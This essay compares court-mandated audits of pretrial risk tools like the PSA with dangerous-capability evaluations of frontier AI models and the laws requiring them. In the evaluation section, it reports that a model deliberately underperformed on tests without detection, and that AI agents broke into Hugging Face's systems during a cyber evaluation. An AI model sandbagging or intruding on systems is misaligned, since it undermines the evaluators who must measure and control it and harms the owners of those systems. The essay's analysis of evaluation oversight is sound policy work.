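# What mandated audits of pretrial risk tools teach about mandated dangerous-capability evaluations

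## What are pretrial risk tools and dangerous-capability evaluations?

A pretrial risk tool is a points-based instrument that US courts use to estimate how likely a released defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before trial. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could substantially help with severely harmful acts, such as making a biological weapon, or carry them out itself. Some laws require researchers to check pretrial tools against what released defendants went on to do. More recently, governments have begun to require or ask developers of the most advanced AI models to test them for dangerous capabilities.

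Pretrial risk tools and dangerous-capability evaluations follow the same basic steps. Someone works out a score, a written policy attaches consequences to it, and a person with authority decides whether to release the defendant or the AI model. Courts have used this process longer, and their experience with checking the tools is documented.

### Scoring a defendant

After an arrest, a judge decides whether to jail the person until trial or release them, and under what conditions. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used tool for informing that decision. Skog and Lacoe report in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* that the foundation now called Arnold Ventures developed it using 750,000 cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, testing hundreds of factors and keeping nine. The score uses the person's age, current charge and record with the courts, but not their housing, employment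 or family.

The tool produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for any new arrest during release, and a yes-or-no "violence flag" for a new arrest on a violent charge. Failure to appear means missing a hearing and having the court issue a warrant or something similar in response. The points below come from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by the project that trains courts to use the tool. A dash means the factor does not count toward that outcome.

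| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offense is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offense is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
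| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Failures to appear in past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Failure to appear longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Past sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

(The table has eleven rows because two of the nine factors have a variant.)

Police arrest Reed, an invented 21-year-old defendant, for shoplifting. Reed has another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction that ended in a fine, and one missed hearing from last year.

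For failure to appear, Reed gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing, a total of 4. A table converts the total to a score from 1 to 6: 0 points gives a 1, 1 point a 2, 2 points a 3, 3 or 4 points a 4, 5 or 6 points a 5, and 7 points a 6, so Reed's score is 4.

On the new-arrest scale, Reed gets 2 points for age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanor and 1 for the missed hearing, for a total of 7. The bands are wider here (0, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–13), and 7 points gives a score of 5. If Reed were 23 with the same record, the total would be 5 points and the score would be 4.

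On the violence scale, Reed gets 1 point for the pending charge and 1 for the conviction. A flag requires 4 points, so Reed is not flagged. If the arrest had been for assault, Reed would have received 2 more points and been flagged. The two six-point scores would not have changed, because they don't depend on the nature of the current charge.

The terms of use in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) bar courts and other users from changing the factors or points. They also require users to calculate scores with software. Scoring by hand, as in the example above, is "strictly prohibited".

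### From score to advice

The release matrix turns Reed's 4 and 5 into guidance for the judge. It is a local policy table with one score along each side and a level of supervision in each box. Judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and others in the county or state write it together. In Montana Courts' *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026), Reed's scores fall in Release Level 2 of three, which consists of court reminders, a check-in with a case manager at least once a month, and the basic conditions that apply to everyone. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the same scores fall in Risk Level 4 of five, and a violence flag would have moved Reed up to Level 5.

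One county might advise against releasing anyone with more than a 45 percent chance of a new arrest, while its neighbor releases people at 45 to 50 percent under close supervision. Skog and Lacoe write that such policies "are not empirically based" and reflect how much risk local officials will tolerate.

The judge may ignore the matrix. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* avoids the word "recommendations" and calls the conditions "presumptive", meaning a starting point that other facts about the case can change. It also says courts should use the matrix only after the judge has decided to release the person. San Francisco kept an older design that could return "Release Not Recommended", which let Skog and Lacoe count how often judges departed from the framework. By the first court hearing, judges had released 27 percent of the people with that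 result and had not released 30 percent of those the framework favored for release. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, tells courts to expect some departures. Some are desirable, since a judge knows things that nine factors leave out.

### Validation, AUC and calibration

Finding out whether the PSA works requires a validation study, which compares the scores of people whom judges released with what happened after their release. California's Senate Bill 36, as quoted by Sacramento County Probation (2022), defines validation as measuring both the tool's accuracy and reliability and "any disparate effect or bias". Researchers usually use a different statistic for each part, and a tool can do well on one and badly on the other.

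The first is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who failed had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a county releases five people. Two miss court, with scores of 5 and 3, and three appear, with scores of 4, 2 and 1. Pairing each person who missed court with each person who appeared gives six pairs. The person who missed court had the higher score in every pair except the 3 and the 4, which is five pairs of six, so the AUC is 0.83. Scores assigned at random would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect tool would reach 1.

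Few pretrial tools come near 0.83. By the benchmarks Skog and Lacoe use, 0.55 to 0.63 is fair, 0.64 to 0.70 is moderate and anything above 0.71 is strong.

The AUC measures only ranking, so adding one to every score in the example would not change it. A tool is calibrated if a given score means the same failure rate in every group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women all have a new-arrest score of 4. According to Stanford Law School (2019), 30 percent of people with that score had a new arrest in the data the PSA's developers used to set the scale. If police rearrest 40 of the men and 20 of the women, the overall rate matches the published 30 percent, but that figure is too low for the men and too high for the women. A judge who treats the two groups alike will supervise many of the women too closely or many of the men too loosely.

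The groups can also be places. Here are two invented counties that use the same tool, which gives only a low or a high score.

| | Failures among 100 people with a low score | Failures among 100 people with a high score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 10 | 30 | 0.66 |
| County B | 70 | 90 | 0.66 |

In County A, 40 people failed and 160 did not, which makes 6,400 pairs. The person who failed had the higher score in 2,700 of them (30 × 90), and 3,000 pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half a pair gives an AUC of 4,200 divided by 6,400, or 0.66. County B has the same AUC. Both counties can therefore report that the tool is moderately predictive, even though one in ten people with a low score failed in County A and seven in ten did in County B. The AUC for the two counties combined is still 0.60, which counts as fair. Someone who reported only that figure would not know that a low score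 means such different risks in the two counties.

Real cases are less extreme but similar in kind. San Francisco had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.66 and success rates far below the national ones. The same score can also correspond to different success rates in different places. Montana's matrix gives people with a failure-to-appear score of 5 a 53 percent chance of making all their hearings, based on cases that closed in 2023 to 2025. *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department, gives 69 percent. The Calaveras figure may not reflect local cases. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research fills its template matrices with rates from the studies behind the tool, because a county that has just adopted the PSA cannot know its own rates. Calaveras and Fresno County both list 89 percent for a failure-to-appear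 score of 1.

This matters more for the matrix than for the score. An official who puts "check in once a month" in a box is judging that people in that box fail at a certain rate and that this rate justifies a monthly check-in. If the rate is wrong, the judgment is unsound even if the tool ranks people well.

### Evaluating a model

AI developers usually set out their counterpart to this in a safety framework, a written policy that links evaluation results to safeguards and release decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the whole process.

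A dangerous-capability evaluation begins with a threat scenario, an account of how a model could cause severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A danger qualifies only if it is plausible, severe, and measurable. OpenAI keeps a separate research list for some worrying abilities that do not yet meet its criteria, such as a model's ability to survive and copy itself without permission.

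For each tracked area, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. A model reaches High in biology if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach High, and also during development for those that reach Critical.

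Testers can't measure a threshold like that directly, so they write tasks to stand in for it. In biology, OpenAI's tasks span five stages of making a weapon and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. Most are automated, and each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a result that OpenAI decided in advance would suggest the model may have crossed the actual capability threshold. If the results are unclear, the company can order a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study.

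The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. To match what a determined attacker could get out of the model, OpenAI runs it at its highest settings, in a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best available scaffolds (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks). For example, if a test had an indicative threshold of 40 percent, the same model might fall below it with 25 percent when asked a plain question and exceed it with 50 percent when given tools and repeated attempts. OpenAI therefore treats any single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

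OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the score with other evidence to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, and then whether the safeguards suffice. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, under the oversight of a board committee.

OpenAI went through this whole process in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reported early results so strong that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the testing that followed. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in its training data, OpenAI wrote a new version using 20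 flaws that had become known more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it succeeded against both.

On September 1, OpenAI declared that its model Astra had crossed the threshold. The company released it two days later with monitoring of its tool use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers was to be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work. The overview also reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection when testers told it to, which is a problem for anyone who relies on scores.

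Other developers link scores to release differently. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the stronger safeguards were in place. The rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organized around risk reports and outside review of them. As with release matrices, the people who write these policies decide how much risk to accept and can later change that decision.

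### How the parts correspond

Put side by side, the two practices match up like this.

| Pretrial release | AI model release |
|---|---|
| Defendant | Model |
| Pretrial risk tool, such as the PSA | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
| Reed's 4 and 5 | Astra's 100 percent on ExploitBench |
| Release matrix | Safety framework |
| Check-ins, reminders and other conditions | Monitoring, limits on access and other safeguards |
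| Judge | Whoever approves deployment |
| Missed hearing or new arrest | Severe harm that the model causes or helps with |
| Validation | A check on whether evaluation results predict anything |

The match is loose in places. Most obviously, the judge does not work for the defendant. The last row is the easiest to get wrong. In pretrial terms, running an evaluation on a new model is only scoring one more defendant, though it feels like an audit because it is laborious and technical and can end in bad news. Software scores Reed in an instant, and no one would call the result evidence that the PSA works.

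Evidence of that kind would have to come from many models and from what happened afterward. AUC would measure whether models with higher scores gave attackers more real help than models with lower ones. Calibration would measure whether the same score meant the same danger, whichever company ran the test and however hard it tried to elicit the model's best performance. Safety frameworks depend more on calibration than on ranking because a capability threshold is a claim about a level, and a test could rank every model correctly and still have the threshold in the wrong place.

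Developers check their tests, and some checks come closer to validation than others. OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with newer flaws to make sure the score was accurate, much as a court makes sure that a clerk has counted a defendant's convictions correctly. Deep dives go further. OpenAI describes them as "validating" the automated tests, but they only compare those tests with a more labor-intensive one. This is like a county having psychologists interview its defendants but never looking up who came to court. How much the comparison leaves out depends on the subject. An expert who watches a model break into a real browser has seen the dangerous ability itself, whereas a correct answer about a laboratory procedure is only indirect evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon.

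OpenAI has made at least one comparison with a real event. During a cyber evaluation, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later tested whether the safeguards on its public products would have stopped the agents, and it believes they would have. The test covered only one incident and concerned the safeguards, not the capability scores.

A rule that requires developers to evaluate their models therefore requires them to produce scores, but a duty to check whether those scores are valid has to be written separately. The PSA's terms, for example, require a court that uses the tool to have a process for ensuring that staff score it accurately. They list validating the tool, before use or after a year and then every few years, only under "best practices".

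## What did the laws on pretrial tools require, and was it done?

In October 2019, California enacted Senate Bill 36 (California Legislature, *Pretrial release*, 2019), which requires every local agency that scores defendants for a court to validate its tool and to repeat the validation at regular intervals. In most counties, that agency is the probation department.

Legislators were trying to replace cash bail at the time. In 2018 they had passed a law to abolish it and base release on risk assessment, but opponents forced a referendum before the law could take effect. Many counties were already using risk tools, and SB 36 dealt with checking them. In the bill's preamble, legislators objected that thousands of people were in county jails only because they could not afford bail, and presented validated tools as a better way to decide whom to release, "if used correctly".

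### What SB 36 requires

The central clause sets a deadline for the first study, originally January 1, 2021, and requires a new one at least every three years after that. Each study must cover accuracy and bias, but legislators set no minimum standard for either. A county could find that its tool had an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, publish the study, and lawfully use the tool for another three years. If the county would have kept the tool whatever the study found, the study is a ritual audit, meaning one that meets a legal duty but could not have changed any decision.

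The law lets an agency choose who does the study. The agency may do it itself, hire someone, or work with the Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts.

The study must use the agency's own most recent data. If the agency has none, it may use data from "a similar jurisdiction within California", which the law does not define. The exception makes sense for a county that has just adopted its tool. But it also lets a small county rely on a neighbor's results for years, which is risky because the two counties could differ as much as Counties A and B.

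Agencies must also publish the tool's factors, the points for each, and every validation study. Before choosing a tool, an agency must make sure it can publish all of this, which rules out any vendor who keeps the formula secret.

The Judicial Council has three jobs under the law:

- It keeps a list of the agencies that have met the validation and publication duties.
- It publishes an annual report on outcomes and possible bias. The report must give release rates by gender, race, ZIP code and offense, and the share of released people at each risk level who came to court and stayed out of trouble. For each tool, it must also give the accuracy for different groups and how often judges departed from the recommendation.
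- It sends the courts and the legislature one set of recommendations for reducing bias.

SB 36 has no penalty for missing a deadline. The list comes closest to enforcement, since an agency that did nothing would not appear on it.

### How the bill changed

As introduced in December 2018, the bill would have required counties to keep data on each person they assessed. The March 13, 2019 amendments to the California Legislature's *Pretrial release* (2019) added the duty to validate, in a much stricter form than the one that became law. The middle column below comes from a later California Legislature draft.

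| | March 2019 draft | Later draft | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest gap between studies | 6 months | 3 years | 3 years |
| Bias | Research must show that the tool minimizes bias | Research must show that the tool minimizes disparate impact | The study must measure any disparate effect or bias |
| Groups in the bias test | Not listed | Race, ethnicity, gender, age, economic circumstances, disability | Gender, race, ethnicity |
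| Data for the study | Not specified | Local, or from a similar county | Local, or from a similar county |
| Annual public report | None | From each agency | From the Judicial Council |

Six months was probably never workable. A study of pretrial outcomes can count only people whose cases have ended, because until then they may still miss a hearing. A small county has few such cases in six months. Sacramento's second study used more than two years of completed cases.

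The change to the bias duty mattered more. Under both drafts, a tool counted as validated only if research had shown that it kept bias to a minimum, so an agency could not lawfully have used a tool that failed this test. Under the final law, an agency complies fully even if it finds bias.

There is a reasonable case for the weaker duty. The drafts did not define how small a disparity had to be to count as minimal. Counties also can't fix the PSA themselves, because its terms of use forbid changing the factors or points. A county with a bad result could only have dropped the tool, perhaps for something worse. But legislators could still have required a lesser response, such as a public explanation or a change to the release matrix, and the final text includes neither.

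The later draft would have required each agency to publish its own annual report and, from 2023, to list any policy changes it had made to reduce the biases it had found. This would have created a public record of whether the studies led to changes in each county. The California Legislature then made the Judicial Council responsible for the report and dropped the requirement to list policy changes. Now only the preamble addresses such changes, stating that legislators intend agencies to adopt policies that reduce bias.

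Money probably explains part of the retreat. The March draft counted as a "state-mandated local program", and California's constitution requires the state to reimburse counties for such programs. In the final text, a pretrial services agency is one that "elects" to perform assessments, and the official summary no longer describes the bill as a local mandate. Agencies in the state's pilot program, and others that the state funds to perform assessments, must supply data for the annual report, but the rest must do so only "as long as sufficient funding is provided".

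Legislators then postponed the deadlines before the first one arrived. The California Legislature's *Judiciary omnibus* (2020), an August 2020 bill, gave agencies until July 1, 2021 to validate their tools. It moved the first annual report from December 2020 to June 2021, and the recommendations on bias from July 2022 to January 2023. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2020), an analysis of the bill, attributes the extensions to the pending referendum on cash bail. Voters rejected the bail law that November, but SB 36 did not depend on it and stayed in force.

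### Did agencies validate their tools?

The Judicial Council did much of the work. In 2019 the legislature had given it $75 million for a pilot program, which 17 of the state's 58 county courts joined, according to the Judicial Council of California's *SB 36* (2023), an annual report under the law. The pilot courts and their local partners had to supply the council with records that could be linked from booking to the end of the case.

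The Judicial Council of California used those records, from cases between October 2019 and December 2020, to validate four tools: the PSA, the pretrial tool of the Ohio Risk Assessment System, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI), and a revised version of the VPRAI. It also produced a PSA validation in 2022. The Center for Effective Public Policy (2025), a nonprofit that trains courts to use the PSA, was still presenting that validation three years later.

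The council organized its studies by tool, but some counties also have their own. Judging by its file name, the Los Angeles County (2021) validation of the PSA was finalized on July 1, 2021, the day of the deadline. Sacramento County Probation's second PSA study is from October 2022, long before the three years were up. Outside the pilot, Skog and Lacoe's study of San Francisco dates from 2021. RDA Consulting's *Ohio Risk Assessment System Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Study* (2024), commissioned by Yolo County's probation department, appeared that April, three months before any tool validated on the July 2021 deadline would have been due for revalidation.

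Second-round studies do exist, and some counties kept to the timetable. Kings County was in the pilot, but its version of the Virginia tool, the VPRAI-O, is not among the four tools that the Judicial Council of California validated. According to the council's *SB 36* (2024), its annual report from that December, it had only 17 usable records for the VPRAI-O after more than four years of data collection. A usable record needs a score, a release and a finished case, and the council does not calculate failure rates from fewer than 30. No other pilot county was still using the VPRAI-O, so the exception for similar counties would have been of little help.

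Counties also change tools, and SB 36 does not set a separate deadline for a newly adopted one. Alameda, Nevada and Sierra Counties switched to the PSA in 2022. Sierra switched on July 11, four days after it started sending the state only summary data, so the council has no individual records for checking the PSA there.

The other 41 counties are harder to assess. Fresno County was not in the pilot but posts the Judicial Council's four studies. The law may well allow this, as long as one of the counties studied is "similar". Calaveras County Probation's *SB 36 Pretrial Release* is a short web page that names the PSA and links to the council's site for everything else, which is reasonable for a county that was in the pilot. Siskiyou County Probation's *SB36 Pretrial Compliance* provides supporting documents but still lists the January 2021 deadline that legislators replaced in August 2020.

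The Center for Effective Public Policy's 2025 slides for California probation officials included a poll that asked, "Has your jurisdiction completed a local validation of the PSA?" The choices were yes, no and not sure. An official whose county relied on the state's study could answer "no" and still be within the law. "Not sure" is harder to excuse, because the deadline had passed four years earlier and the county should have been publishing its study.

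The state's list of compliant agencies should show who obeyed the law, but it is unclear whether the Judicial Council of California keeps one. *Pretrial Release*, the council's web page on SB 36, introduces the annual reports, the validation studies and the report on bias, but the introduction does not mention a list. Without one, nobody can say what share of California's counties complied, and a county that ignored the law has little reason to worry.

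### The annual reports

The Judicial Council of California sent its recommendations on bias, *Bias Mitigation in Pretrial Processing* (2023), to the legislature on January 20, nineteen days after the deadline. The annual reports have been later. They are due by June 30, but the 2023 report appeared in July and the 2024 report in December. It is unclear whether a 2025 report followed.

Both reports cover only the 17 pilot courts. In the December 2024 report, the Judicial Council of California said the requirements apply only where there is enough funding and the court can supply case-level data, meaning a separate record for each person. It said only the pilot courts had the infrastructure for this.

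That reading is open to question. The law also covers agencies "otherwise funded by the state to perform risk assessments", and it doesn't require the funding to be sufficient. Since 2021 the state has funded pretrial programs in every county, and those programs include risk assessment. If that funding counts, the report should cover all 58 counties. In the council's defense, the 2021 money came with a separate, simpler reporting form, and legislators let the council decide what data it needs. Still, the council was interpreting its own duty, and it chose the narrower interpretation.

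Four of the 17 counties stopped reporting case-level data because their computer systems could not keep producing it, and moved to the simpler form. Modoc switched in June 2021, Sierra in July 2022, Tulare in August 2022 and Kings in January 2023. The form records totals, such as how many people police booked and how many left jail. It does not link anyone's score to what that person did later, so researchers cannot use it to validate a tool.

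Los Angeles stopped sending data on January 23, 2023, because the county was upgrading its case management systems. This was by far the largest loss, since Los Angeles accounts for 54 percent of the roughly 1.2 million bookings that the December 2024 report lists by county. That figure is somewhat inflated because the county could not separate new arrests from other bookings. By the end of 2023, 12 of California's 58 counties were still supplying the records that a validation study needs.

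The council also published none of the four ZIP code breakdowns that legislators had required. About 66 percent of cases had no ZIP code, down from 76 percent in the 2023 report. Most recorded ZIP codes had fewer than 30 people, and the council withholds figures for groups that small to protect their privacy. The law began with a complaint about jailing the poor, but it asks for figures on income only "if feasible". The ZIP code breakdowns might have been a rough guide to income.

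The council could compare recommendations with judges' decisions in only 12 counties, partly because some agencies pass the score along without a recommendation. To report each tool's accuracy by group, the council gave the rates at which people came to court and avoided new charges, and it referred readers to the validation studies for a complete analysis.

The Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026), which the council wrote under a budget law rather than SB 36, gives more recent figures. By then all 58 courts used a pretrial risk tool, and 37 used the PSA or were moving to it. Agencies had produced 191,381 assessments in the year to June 2025. Thirty-three courts had sent all the data the budget program required, and the rest had sent part of it. Los Angeles was missing from the year's statewide figures. The council was helping Los Angeles and Santa Clara start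 sending case-level data, and expected both to be ready by mid-2026.

Annual reporting at least made a problem in the data visible to the council's staff, who could fix it. They noticed that the number of assessments in San Joaquin County had not risen in line with bookings, and found ways to match records across the county's separate files. This substantially increased the share of assessments they could link to a booking, and so the number of cases available for later validation.

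State funding to the courts for the pretrial program fell from about $69 million in 2024–25 to $64 million in 2025–26, and the council expected it to fall to $49 million in 2026–27. Counties that choose to send case-level data will get help only as far as funding allows. Under the council's reading of SB 36, the cuts could also reduce the number of counties that have to report.

### Virginia and the First Step Act

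Virginia, where two of California's four validated tools originated, requires by law that its Department of Criminal Justice Services develop a risk assessment tool for pretrial agencies, but sets no timetable for validating it. Studies of the state's tool, the VPRAI, came out in 2003, 2009 and 2016. Under California's three-year rule, Virginia would have needed at least four more studies between the first one and the end of 2015, but it had one. Virginia did have an advantage over California, because a single study could cover the whole state. It has since changed its tool.

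The First Step Act, a 2018 federal law on prisons and sentencing, is much stricter. It requires the US attorney general to review and validate the government's risk assessment system for prisoners every year and to publish the review. The attorney general must look for unwarranted differences in reoffending between demographic groups that the tool places in the same risk class, then revise the tool to reduce them as far as possible. California's legislators removed two similar provisions from SB 36, a short interval between validations and a duty to address bias.

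The tool, PATTERN, estimates the chance that a federal prisoner will reoffend after leaving prison, and it affects who can use credits toward earlier release. Federal courts use a separate tool, the PTRA, for decisions about release before trial, and the Act's annual review does not cover it. An annual review is far more practical for PATTERN because one federal department holds its records, whereas California has to combine the files of jails, courts and probation departments in dozens of counties.

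| Duty | Interval | Who carries it out | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 36: validate each tool | By July 1, 2021, then at least every 3 years | The agency, or anyone it works with | State studies on 2019–2020 cases, and a PSA study in 2022; Los Angeles in July 2021; Sacramento's second in October 2022; Yolo in April 2024; many counties unclear |
| SB 36: list compliant agencies | No date | Judicial Council | Unclear |
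| SB 36: report on outcomes and bias | By June 30 each year | Judicial Council | Reports in July 2023 and December 2024, on pilot courts only |
| SB 36: recommend ways to reduce bias | Once, by January 1, 2023 | Judicial Council | January 20, 2023 |
| Virginia: develop a pretrial tool | None for validation | Department of Criminal Justice Services | Studies in 2003, 2009 and 2016 |
| First Step Act: review and validate the prison tool | Every year | US attorney general | First reviews covered 2020 and 2021 |

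No such law covered most pretrial tools in the United States when California passed SB 36. In a 2019 survey, 45 percent of jurisdictions had validation studies. The National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA, 2024) has since compiled a table of studies from around the country that notes whether each found bias. Kentucky and Minnesota each appear twice, with studies two or three years apart. The entry for the federal PTRA dates from 2018 and Virginia's from 2016. Minnesota's 2021 study did not test for gender bias and Kentucky's 2023 study did not test for racial bias, so neither would count as validation under SB 36.

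## What do current rules require of frontier-model evaluations?

The rules on AI evaluation are newer and vaguer than those on pretrial tools. EU law has required developers to evaluate their most powerful models since August 2025. California requires large developers to write a policy for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it and publish the results, and New York will require much the same from January 1, 2027. The US federal government relies on voluntary promises.

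SB 36 requires California's counties to compare risk scores with what happened afterward. None of the AI rules requires such a comparison. The EU's code of practice comes closest, because it directs developers to make sure test results hold outside the test, but signing it is voluntary.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers.

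Article 55 covers only models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission, only a small number of companies have such models.

Article 55 does not specify when to test or who should do it. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that developers should evaluate a model before first putting it on the market, and that testing can be "internal or independent external". A developer can therefore comply with Article 55 without involving an outsider. Developers should also keep assessing risks after release, but the recital sets no fixed interval for doing so.

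Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the company to restrict or recall it. California's Judicial Council has no comparable power over a county that neglects SB 36. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

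### The EU code of practice

Article 55 leaves most practical questions open, so the Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but a company that does not sign must still meet Article 55 and show the Commission how it does so.

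The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to assess a model fully before release and to run lighter tests during development, at points they choose in advance. They send the AI Office a "Model Report" on the results, which they must update if something undermines its conclusions, such as the model gaining new tools. For their most capable models, they must update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one is about to replace it.

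Each signatory sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. If a model fails them, the company must act immediately, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It might add safeguards, delay the release or withdraw a model already on sale. Of the current rules, this one most clearly ties a bad result to a decision, although the company judges whether the result is bad.

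The code also goes beyond the Act on outside testing. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess the model. A company is exempt if it cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts, or if it has already shown that the model is about as safe as one that went through the full process.

The exemption for similar models resembles the one in SB 36 that lets a county without data use a study from a similar county, but the code defines similarity more carefully. Among other conditions, the new model must not score noticeably higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks. If those benchmarks miss a dangerous ability, the company can wrongly conclude that the two models are similar, and no outsider has to check.

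Under the code, evaluators should get "adequate access", which can include the model's written reasoning, its internal activity, and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The version with fewer safeguards matters because a model that refuses to answer dangerous questions scores low even if it could answer them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice.

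The AI Office receives the full report. Signatories publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so a researcher outside the Commission may see very little.

### California's SB 53

California took nearly the opposite approach to publication. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, and comply with" a safety framework and post it online. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, responds to the results, and uses outside assessors.

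The law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The others must publish a report with each new model, but according to the law firm ZwillGen, it covers only basic matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A small company could therefore train a very dangerous model without having to tell the public about its dangers. Legislators wrote in the findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed".

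When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also disclose the involvement of third-party evaluators "(if any)", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) puts it, so a company that uses none can comply by saying so. The company can put this information in the system card, a technical document that developers often publish alongside a model, and can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

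The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. The public does not see these summaries.

SB 53 sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. The legal effect of a bad result depends on the company's own framework. If a model crosses a threshold in the framework, the company must take whatever step the framework requires, which could be a pause or only a meeting. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

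The framework still has more force than a release matrix, because a large developer that departs from its framework breaks the law, whereas a judge can depart from the matrix in any case. But a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the law counts as large, so a single penalty would probably not deter such a company from an important release.

An earlier version of SB 53, analyzed by the California State Assembly, would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to let the "nascent industry of AI auditors" grow. The final law doesn't require them. The audits would have checked only whether companies followed their own safety protocols, so an auditor could have confirmed that a company ran every test it had promised without assessing whether the tests were any good. California's legislators had also weakened SB 36 before passing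 it, but the provision they gave up in that bill concerned bias in the pretrial risk tools themselves.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. Hochul objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, signed on March 27, 2026, closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act now defines large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

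The main difference is who enforces the Act. New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will have a new office for the Act with broad power to write rules. The state attorney general can also enforce parts of it, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The power to write rules could matter more than the larger penalties. California's attorney general can enforce only what SB 53 already requires, whereas New York's regulator may be able to specify what a developer must report about its tests. It is too early to know whether the regulator will do so, or how much the Act would let it require.

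### Does federal law override the states?

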